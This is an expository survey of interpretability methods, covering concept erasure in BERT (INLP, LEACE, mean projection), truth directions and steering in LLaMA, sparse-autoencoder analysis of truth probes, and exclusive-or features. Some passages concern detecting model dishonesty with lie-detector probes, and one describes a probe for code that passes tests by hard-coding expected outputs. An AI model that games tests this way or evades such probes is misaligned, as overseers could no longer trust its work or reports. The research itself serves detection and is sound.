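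The last two columns are controls. Almost any edit to a network does some harm, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of *random* directions. If that does as much harm as INLP, there is no evidence that the property matters. For the second control, which tests whether INLP removed much besides the property, they attached the correct ("gold") label, as a vector of 32 numbers, to each edited activation and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

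By these tests, BERT uses parts of speech, dependency labels and named entities to predict words. A probe can identify phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, but removing that information doesn't hurt word prediction at all. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09. The phrase boundary result is more convincing than this correlation, because there were so few properties and the number of directions removed varied widely between them.

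When the target word is masked, BERT predicts it correctly 57% of the time. Using INLP to remove information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while random removal lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries in this setting.

Hiding the word also gave the best evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. After Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse tags, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. On nouns it fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, a tagger classed 3,982 of BERT's predictions as nouns or verbs, up from 200 before the erasure. Losing part-of-speech information should produce this kind of error, whereas nearly any damage could lower overall accuracy.

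The gold-label control raised accuracy for fine tags from 12% to 93%, but some of that recovery may come from retraining the output layer. A tag alone can't identify a word, so the edited activations must still have held most of the information about which word it was, in a form the original output layer couldn't use. A run with retraining but no labels would show how much of the recovery comes from retraining.

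### How INLP can remove the wrong thing

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) criticised amnesic probing more fundamentally. They proved that a probe trained for the widest margin can use unrelated features even when the concept's own features would give it 100% accuracy.

A probe trained to predict gender can also use profession, even when gender alone would be enough. Suppose one coordinate of an activation records gender and a second records profession, which is either +1 or −1. Two people of one gender are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two of the other are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the gender coordinate classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also classifies all four correctly, but its margin is √2, or about 1.41. A support vector machine, the kind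 of probe INLP used on BERT, maximizes the margin, so it weights both coordinates equally.

Projecting out that direction moves the four points to (0, 0), (2, −2), (0, 0) and (−2, 2). A classifier that reads profession from the second coordinate, and has never used gender, can no longer determine the profession of two of the four people. The average positions of the genders still differ, so INLP runs again and removes the only remaining direction, along with all remaining information about profession.

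Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in real classifiers. They trained classifiers that did not use a chosen concept and then applied INLP to remove it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Its accuracy fell to chance whenever the data used for INLP had any correlation between negation and contradiction. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation. Stopping INLP early can also make a classifier start to depend on the concept. In a synthetic dataset where the concept was sentence length, changing the length shifted a partly edited classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points.

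Comparing INLP with random removal won't catch this error. The directions INLP mistakenly removes matter for the task, so removing them does more harm than removing random ones, just as it would if the model had used the concept. The gold-label control is more likely to catch the error, because adding someone's gender back does not restore their profession. But if gender and profession are strongly correlated, even that control could miss it.

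### Mean projection and LEACE

The newer methods find the directions to remove without training a probe. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed mean projection, which removes the direction between the two class averages. With more than two classes, it removes one direction per class, from the average of that class to the average of everything else. In the example above, the averages for the two genders are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so mean projection sets the gender coordinate to zero and leaves the profession coordinate unchanged.

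LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from the paper *LEACE* (2023), also equalises the class averages, but with the smallest possible edit. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and without correlations, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P picks out the directions that covary with the label. For the four people, LEACE sends each point (x, y) to (−y, y). It keeps the profession coordinate and replaces gender with the best linear guess from profession. The average squared change is 4, compared with 5 for mean projection.

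LEACE's guarantee rests on a proof that these three statements are equivalent:

- Every class has the same average activation.
- No coordinate of the activation has any covariance with the label.
- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss.

Logistic regression and support vector machines both minimise convex losses. Among all linear edits (with a constant added) that make these statements true, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

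LEACE's guarantee does not rule out every linear probe that can read the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when the two classes have equal averages. For example, along some direction every false statement might score 0, while 90% of true statements score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.9, and a cut-off placed by hand at 0.5 would classify 95% of a balanced set correctly. Standard training would not find that cut-off, because it minimizes a convex loss rather than the error rate. LEACE also leaves nonlinear information in place, and its guarantee applies to the distribution used to fit it, so small traces can remain in new data.

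LEACE also cannot separate a concept from its correlates. If one profession has more women than another, profession covaries with gender, and LEACE's guarantee requires editing both. In a test on short biographies, erasing gender from BERT's activations lowered accuracy at predicting people's professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. The correlation could make a small loss like this unavoidable.

### Repeating the BERT experiment

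*LEACE* also repeats amnesic probing on BERT, with 18 part-of-speech tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 independent dimensions, but a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE needed to remove only 17 to prevent this. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the whole procedure, including the controls, for three of the original six properties. The table gives word prediction accuracy in percent when the target word is visible. Each random row gives the accuracy after removing as many random directions as the method above it removes. The unedited model scores 94.1.

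| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, as many as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

In two of the three cases, random removal hurt more than INLP, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses those properties. Mean projection and LEACE always hurt more than their random controls. They also did better on the gold-label test, where accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties. With INLP it reached 87% for dependency labels and 92% for fine tags. (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues emphasise the gains from adding labels, but their set-up for this test had already cut accuracy below 6% for every method, so the final scores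 are more useful.)

INLP's two failures are partly an artefact of the control. INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels and 765 for fine tags. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions leaves nothing and removing 765 leaves three dimensions. INLP's directions overlap much more. With the target word hidden, removing 738 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425. The random control thus destroyed more than INLP did, which makes it a poor comparison at that scale, although INLP still removed far more than it needed to.

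For the newer methods, the random control has the opposite problem of changing the activations too little. For dependency labels with the target word hidden, removing 41 random directions left activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, compared with 0.89 after LEACE and 0.81 after mean projection. The control matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. Removing directions that are unrelated to grammar but carry as much variance as those the methods remove would be a harder test.

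The 2025 results support the claim that BERT uses parts of speech and dependency labels, but the effects are much smaller. Elazar and colleagues had measured losses of 87 points for dependency labels, 82 for fine tags and 32 for coarse tags. With LEACE, the losses are 7, 23 and 4 points respectively. Most of the original loss evidently came from removing other information along with the labels, and fine tags now matter more than dependency labels. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report figures from a single run, but further runs, mainly of INLP, gave similar results.

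The evidence that function words depend most on parts of speech also holds up, though with exceptions. Accuracy on determiners fell by 68 points with either new method, while accuracy on nouns changed by about 5 points or less. INLP had also lowered accuracy on particles by 44 points, but the newer methods did not lower it at all. These samples look tiny, since the percentages for determiners are consistent with a total of 34 words.

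Probe accuracy remains a poor guide to importance. Coarse tags are the easiest of the three properties to read, but removing them does the least damage with every method. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for named entities or phrase boundaries. The phrase-boundary result probably still holds, because INLP removed 22 to 36 directions without harm and LEACE would remove only one. It is less certain that BERT uses named entities, because the 11-point loss could again be mostly collateral damage.

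The LEACE paper also reports erasing part-of-speech information from larger models, at every layer in turn. For LLaMA 7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method, which ignores correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24, so the choice of eraser affects how important the concept appears. For Pythia 12B, LEACE raised loss to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from guessing words by frequency alone. Losing grammar shouldn't make a model worse than one that ignores context, so part of the effect is probably that later layers received activations unlike those they were trained on.

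### Complete edits and specific edits

An ideal edit would be *complete*, changing everything the model encodes about the target property, and *specific*, leaving all other properties intact. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both for several methods. (They call specificity "selectivity", which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure.)

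They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door" and edited whether the subject was singular or plural. The other property was the number of the noun just before the blank, here "keys". Separate "validation" probes, trained on data where the two properties were independent, then read both from the edited activations. If a validation probe gives the subject a probability p of being singular, the completeness of a removal is

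1 − 2|p − ½|

so it reaches 1 when the probe is undecided. Specificity is 1 minus the change in the validation probe's prediction for the other property, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

In the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a specificity of 0.78. At that completeness, the validation probe still gave one of the two answers a probability of about 83% on average. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries, turning singular into plural. It had a completeness of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.72. Methods that adjust the activation so that a nonlinear probe misclassifies it had a completeness of 0.73 to 0.89, but a specificity of only 0.37 to 0.40. Making any of the edits stronger eventually damaged the other property. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12.

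Canby and colleagues conclude that researchers should change a property's value and not erase it. They argue that no English sentence has a subject without a number, so an "erased" activation corresponds to no possible input. That could also explain INLP's low completeness. The validation probes trained only on ordinary activations, and their answers may mean little on activations that no sentence produces. Training new probes after the edit would give a fairer measure of what INLP left behind. (Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE.)

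AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb from 98.6% to almost zero by editing the last layer at the position of the missing verb. By that layer, the activation has to contain BERT's choice between "lock" and "locks", and a probe for the subject's number may just be reading that choice. The drop may therefore be weaker evidence that BERT uses the subject's number than its size suggests. Edits at earlier layers are better evidence of how BERT arrived at its choice.

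### When an edit changes nothing

According to *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, a model that keeps its accuracy after someone suppresses a property does not need that property. The model may still use it, though. Suppose two coordinates are both +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and the next layer chooses the verb by the sign of their sum. If we delete one coordinate, the size of the sum shrinks from 2 to 1 but its sign stays the same, so every answer is unchanged even though the model used that coordinate each time. Barez and colleagues cite this kind of redundancy and alternative pathways through the model as reasons why unchanged performance doesn't prove that information is unused.

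Redundancy has misled researchers. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) reports that models encode syntax redundantly. Edits guided by ordinary probes missed syntax's causal role in question answering, but adding dropout to the probes revealed it. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), switching off the single unit that best separated function words from content words had almost no effect on a language model. Removing the whole direction for that distinction raised loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did, mostly at function words. In *Refit the Probe*, too, erasing a whole subspace revealed that the models depended on what the probes read.

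Complete linear erasure removes duplicates in the same activation. In the example, LEACE would remove both coordinates because both covary with the label. Later layers can still work the property out again from other information. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the target word visible, probes on subsequent layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points after erasure in the later layers. Elazar and colleagues also left BERT's special tokens unedited, so the information may also have reached subsequent layers through those tokens. The main result for phrase boundaries is less open to this objection, because that edit came after the last layer, when only word scoring remained. That result leaves open whether BERT used phrase boundaries earlier.

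*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives an example where both explanations are possible. The researchers removed the direction that best identified memorised text in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The signal at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161 but partly recovered two layers later, and the model still recited the text. The researchers conclude that the readable signal and the recall occupy separate directions, but it is also possible that the model was using the signal that remained or returned.

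An edit is most convincing when it produces a specific change the researchers predicted. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), researchers gave models descriptions of objects in boxes and an instruction to remove one object. Probes found a "removed" signal at both the object's token and the box's token. The researchers erased each signal in turn and checked whether the model would again list the removed object as present. Only erasing the signal at the object's token had that effect.

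## True and false statements: equal accuracy, unequal causal effect

A mistake about how a model represents truth could do much more harm than a similar mistake about how BERT represents noun phrases. Many researchers have looked for a truth direction, a single direction in a model's activations along which true statements score higher than false ones. They hope to use it to detect and change what a model treats as true, but these two uses can require different directions. In one influential experiment, two probes classified statements about equally well, yet adding one probe's direction to the activations changed the model's answers about six times as much as adding the other's.

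### Simple statements and two probes

That experiment comes from *The Geometry of Truth*, in which Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied LLaMA-2, a family of open-weight language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used fixed templates to write short statements about where cities are ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), what Spanish words mean in English, and how numbers compare. Some statements added "not", and others joined two claims with "and" or "or". For the cities, they drew each country as often for false statements as it appeared in true ones, so an ending like "China" didn't indicate whether a statement was true.

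True statements are often also probable text, so a probe trained to detect truth could detect probability instead. Among the Spanish translations, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the log probability that the 70B model gave the statement. Among the negated translations, the correlation was −0.89. Negation can make a false statement more probable than a true one. For example, "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark therefore added a set of 10,000 non-factual passages that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. A probe trained on these passages learns to detect likelihood without learning anything about truth.

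To decide where to probe, they used activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt ending in a true claim about Toronto, copied its activations one at a time into a run with a false claim about Chicago, and checked whether the answer moved towards "TRUE". The activations that mattered were at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. The probes read activations from the statement's last word and full stop.

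Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression with a method they call mass-mean probing, which uses the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, μ⁺ − μ⁻. They used the plain difference to test on other datasets and to change the model's behaviour, but used Fisher's discriminant when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements. In the two larger models, the two kinds of probe transferred to new datasets about equally well.

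### The normalised indirect effect

The causal test used Spanish translations, whichever dataset the probe's direction came from. Each prompt gave two translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third for the model to label. Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones.

Let PD be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. PD⁺ is its value for true statements, PD⁻ its value for false ones, and PD* its value for false ones after the edit. The normalised indirect effect is

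NIE = (PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

with PD⁺ and PD⁻ swapped when the edit is meant to make true statements look false. An NIE of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. If PD were −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, an NIE of 0.77 would bring the false ones up to about 0.43, but an NIE of 0.13 would leave them at −0.59.

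| Direction learned from | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | difference of means | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and their negations | regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | difference of means | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
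| "Larger than" | regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
| "Larger than" | difference of means | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | difference of means | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of means | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

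On the 13B model, the difference of means has a much larger effect than regression for every training set, although Marks and Tegmark report that the probes classify the translations with very similar accuracy. On the 70B model, the gap mostly closes, and regression has the larger effect in two of the eight comparisons that use true and false statements. Accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing training data. Adding "smaller than" to "larger than" makes the probes more accurate on the translations, but on the 13B model it reduces the effect of the difference of means from .71 and .79 to .26 and .53.

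The direction from likely text gives the strangest result. As a truth probe, it does worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge, yet on the 13B model its difference-of-means version scores .70 and .54 for causal effect. Marks and Tegmark leave this an open question. The choice of test statements may explain much of it, since truth and probability almost coincide among the Spanish translations. An edit that made a statement seem likely would therefore be hard to tell from one that made it seem true. Repeating the test on negated translations, where truth and probability are opposed, would distinguish the two explanations.

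The same doubt applies to the direction from statements about cities alone, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85. The direction from those statements and their negations is better evidence that the model uses truth. The correlation for the negations was −0.63, so much of probability's influence should cancel.

Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated the difference-of-means experiment on the 13B model to demonstrate their interpretability software. They obtained causal effects of .88 and .98, close to the original .85 and .97. They did not repeat the interventions with regression, so the contrast between the two probes still rests on the original results. The causal effects matched the original ones more closely than the probe accuracies did, which differed by up to 10.5 percentage points.

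### Why the better classifier can be a worse lever

Marks and Tegmark suspected that regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features. A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose the average true activation minus the average false one is (6, 0), so the class averages differ only in the first coordinate. Every activation has noise with variance 1 in all directions, plus extra noise with variance 9 along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together, which might come from an unrelated feature such as the topic of the statement. The covariance matrix Σ then has 5.5 in both diagonal entries and 4.5 in the other two.

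The difference of means reads only the first coordinate. Noise there has a standard deviation of √5.5, or 2.35, and each class average is 3 from the boundary, so the probe is right 90.0% of the time. The best classifier, which here is Fisher's discriminant, has weights

Σ⁻¹ (6, 0) = (3.3, −2.7)

which are tilted 39 degrees from the difference of means. The second coordinate carries no information about truth on its own, but it shares the diagonal noise with the first, so subtracting some of it cancels much of that noise. Accuracy rises to 98.7%.

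However, (3.3, −2.7) is an odd direction for changing the model, because it lowers the second coordinate, which is no lower for true statements than for false ones. Neuroscientists who decode brain scans call the weights a filter and the direction in which the classes differ a pattern. Multiplying the filter by Σ recovers the pattern, which here is (6, 0). Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the tilted direction when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the data is unlimited.

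The example has an accuracy gap of nearly nine points, while the real probes were about equally accurate on the translations. Transfer to a new dataset could explain the difference, because a tilt that suits one dataset can be useless or harmful on another. If the extra noise in the new statements ran along the other diagonal, where one coordinate rises as the other falls, the tilted probe's accuracy would drop to 77%, while that of the difference of means would stay at 90.0%.

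### How much of the gap is step size

The two probes also pushed the activations by different distances. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction θ so that, by the probe's own score, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. Write Δ for μ⁺ − μ⁻. For a probe with weights w, the rule requires w · θ = w · Δ, and since θ points along w,

θ = (w · Δ / ‖w‖²) w

This is the projection of Δ onto w. Its length is ‖Δ‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the probe and the difference of means, so a tilted probe always gets a shorter step. In the example, the difference of means moves an activation by 6 units, while the tilted probe moves it by 4.6. The tilted probe's step is (3.6, −2.9), so it covers only 3.6 of the 6 units that separate true from false.

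That fraction, 60%, is cos² φ. One factor of cos φ comes from the shorter step and the other from the error in its direction. If the model's answers changed only with movement along Δ, and in proportion to it, regression's NIE of .13 against .77 would correspond to a tilt of about 66 degrees. The shorter step would then account for half of the reduction on a logarithmic scale. This is only a rough guide, because probabilities do not change in proportion to movement along Δ.

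Under the scaling rule, if the model's later layers computed truth with exactly the regression probe's weights, both edits would shift the result by w · Δ and have equal effects. The large gap between their effects on the 13B model is therefore evidence that the model computes truth differently from the regression probe. The difference of means is a safer choice when nobody knows how the model computes truth, because it shifts *any* linear readout by the full gap between the class averages. This holds only for statements like those used to compute the averages, so the method's success on Spanish words after training on cities was not guaranteed.

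Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed the difference in step size. They took three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and built a series of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

A small λ gives a probe that corrects for noise, and a large λ gives the difference of means. For each direction, they chose the intervention strength that changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount. They then measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the true answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

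With λ set to the average noise variance per dimension, about where the probes detected truth best, steering was only 21% as strong as with the difference of means in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. Step size therefore does not fully explain the gap. At the probe end of the series, the cosine with the difference of means was 0.25 to 0.46 across truthfulness and a second concept, sentiment. Steps along these probe directions could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as large before causing the same side effect, but this did not make up for the difference in direction.

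In these experiments, the difference of means detected the two concepts much less accurately than the best probes, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 compared with 0.96 to 0.98. Gemma was an exception when Sadeghi and Becker used the same wording for probing and steering. The probe with that λ then steered Gemma 1.3 times as strongly as the difference of means, mainly because the difference of means lost two-thirds of its effect. In the other two models, the ratio stayed below 0.3.

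### Statements and their negations

A direction that separates true from false statements well in one dataset can fail to do so in another. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations along the two directions in which they varied most. True and false statements about cities formed clearly separate groups, and so did their negated versions, but the direction from false to true was not always the same for both sets. In the 13B model, the two truth directions were opposite in early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and aligned in later layers. The truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but aligned in the 70B model.

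Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model records two features, truth and something like close association. "Paris" goes with "France" whether or not the sentence contains "not". Suppose truth shifts an activation by t up or down on one axis, and association shifts it by a on the other. The average activations are then

- (t, a) for true and (−t, −a) for false affirmative statements
- (t, −a) for true and (−t, a) for false negated statements

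The cosine between the two truth axes is

(t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

This is close to −1 when association is much stronger than truth, 0 when the two are equally strong, and close to 1 when truth is much stronger. Changing only the ratio of their strengths reproduces the whole sequence. If we pool both kinds of statement, the average difference becomes (2t, 0) and association cancels, which may be why adding negations made the directions from cities more effective on the 13B model.

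*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found the same sequence in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. In layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on the negated versions was about 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, it worked well on both kinds. The AUROC near 0 shows that the probe had found a strong signal, but one that reversed when "not" was added. Tests on affirmative statements alone could not have revealed this reversal.

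Failures of this kind prompted an early dispute about whether the probes or the models caused them. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two published methods for reading beliefs from activations and found that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways, such as to statements with "not". They also objected to the methods on philosophical grounds. They tested the methods on LLaMA 30B, according to the accompanying post, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

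Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that when truth probes fail to generalize to negated statements, the cause is the model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, the kind of probe made almost no difference. When Bao and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones, AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were not creating the truth direction.

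Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, which is a low bar. The choice of layer also matters. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were farthest apart relative to their spread, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. At that layer, Poulis and colleagues found that a general truth direction, which doesn't reverse with "not", and a second direction that does each explained about a third of the variance related to truth. The general direction became dominant only in later layers, so some of the failures on the 8B model may come from using too early a layer.

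Even in later layers, truth probes do not always generalize. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities. Its AUROC was 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement also made the truth direction for simple facts nearly orthogonal to the one found without the question.

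### Comparing directions and moving boundaries

Two probes at right angles can still agree, however, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes A and B with a cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. In Llama-3.3-70B, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between kinds of truth and lying, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. This is less surprising than it sounds, because probe B was trained on labelled examples from the test domain, and a probe whose scores closely follow those of an accurate probe will also be accurate. The measure can explain a failure to transfer, but it cannot be used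 to predict one in a domain without labelled examples.

A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on every domain at once did well on all of them, so a general direction does exist. But in Llama-8B, adding a general direction weakened the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions by 0.07 in log probability, while directions specific to one domain strengthened it by 0.05 on average. Both effects are small, and they may be weak evidence about general directions. The directions came from iterative nullspace projection, which uses classifier weights instead of differences of means, so the tilt that weakened regression could have weakened these too.

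In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how much a probe's boundary between true and other statements changes when the training labels change. They trained linear probes on sixteen models to separate true statements from all others, which included false statements, fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and claims about invented things ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They then relabelled one of these groups as true and retrained the probe. Relabelling the claims about invented things reversed up to 40% of the probe's judgements about truth, with the largest changes for definitions of words. Relabelling fiction reversed at most 8.2%.

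The activations stayed the same throughout, so the flips show only where the relabelled statements lay relative to the true ones. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since the models had probably seen Bikini Bottom in training but not Norminsk. Spelling could also have helped a probe separate the fictional statements, because the fictional names stood out while the invented ones had nearly the same letter patterns as the real ones. For word definitions, the invented claims also outnumbered the true ones by 3,500 to 2,469. Whatever the cause, a boundary that separates true from false statements very well can still be almost arbitrary for claims that are neither.

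### Splitting a truth probe into features

A truth direction that affects behaviour may still combine parts the model uses with parts it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them in Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rebuild each activation h from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

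h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly it is present in this activation. Most of the fᵢ are zero. The dictionary here had 16,384 features. A probe with weights w gives h a score of about Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ), so the size of w · dᵢ measures how strongly the score depends on feature i.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) designed the probe in *Truth is Universal* to work for both affirmative and negated statements. Tiwari and colleagues asked Gemma to label factual statements "True" or "False" and told it to answer incorrectly. The probe still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the features once by the size of w · dᵢ and once by how much a tiny change in fᵢ would change the model's preference for "True" over "False".

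The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. That is about twenty times the overlap expected by chance, but the output is less sensitive to the other 88 features that the probe weights heavily.

Next, Tiwari and colleagues removed groups of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations. Removing 16 features that were in both top lists changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features high only in the probe's ranking and 1% for random features. Removing 54 shared features changed 27%, but that figure is less comparable with the 6% and 1%. On statements held out from the ranking, the results were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, so the shared features still had the largest effect, but by a smaller margin.

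The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference. The 16 features that the probe weighted most made up 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for 16 shared features. Removing the probe's top features moved its score three times as far as removing the shared features did, but changed half as many answers.

Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score on actual statements, which depends on fᵢ as well as w · dᵢ. Removing these changed 17.6% of answers, more than removing the 16 shared features. The probe was therefore useful for finding features that affect the output, but not when features were ranked by weight alone.

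The changes did not make the model more honest. In a run with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Part of the imbalance arose because Gemma had said "True" 710 times before the removal, despite instructions to answer incorrectly, which left few "False" answers to switch. But a larger share of the "True" answers also changed, 12% compared with 4% of the "False" ones. The features seem to have supported saying "True" regardless of the facts, so an experimenter who counted only changed answers could have mistaken a bias towards one word for control over honesty.

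A sparse autoencoder can also fail to capture information that a probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues applied the same analysis to a probe for code that passes its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. The autoencoder's reconstructed activations kept only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing the top features flipped about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstructed activations and almost none on the original ones.

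## Exclusive-or features and function vectors: does the concept generalise?

A truth probe can be almost perfect on plain statements but wrong about nearly every statement containing "not". In 2024, Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued about why linear probes don't fail like this all the time. They focused on the exclusive-or of two features, which is true when exactly one of the features is true.

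Shah and his colleagues tested a method that looks for truth without labels by searching for a probe that gives opposite answers to the "true" and "false" versions of each question. They ended half the questions with the word "banana" and half with "shed", and the method sometimes learned to tell "banana" from "shed". This was puzzling, because a probe for "banana" alone gives both versions of a question the same answer. The method also subtracts each version's average activation, so a linear probe can't tell the versions apart. Shah proposed that the model stores the exclusive-or of "ends in banana" and "says false" along a separate direction, which would let a probe give opposite answers to the two versions.

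Shah suggested that models might give the exclusive-or of two features its own direction because, if both features also have directions, a linear readout can then compute any yes-or-no function of the two. He did not claim that this holds for every pair. Marks still found it hard to believe and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah's claim.

### Reading an exclusive-or from LLaMA-2-13B

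Marks took true and false statements about cities, some with "not", and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. He then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer-14 activations at the final full stop. On held-out statements, a probe detected with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, a feature with no obvious use to the model. He got similar results for every pair of features he tried, including the choice of "true" or "false" and the choice of "banana" or "shed" at the end of random text.

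Marks also linearly erased "not" by subtracting each group's average activation from the negated and plain statements. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not" accurately, but probes could still read the exclusive-or of "not" and "Alice". Erasing a feature linearly therefore doesn't erase its combinations with other features.

The right baseline here is 75% rather than 50%, because the four combinations are equally common and a probe that detects at least one of "Alice" and "not" gets the exclusive-or right in three of them. When Marks shuffled the weights within LLaMA's weight matrices, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" but no longer beat 75% on the exclusive-or, so the model's training seems to matter.

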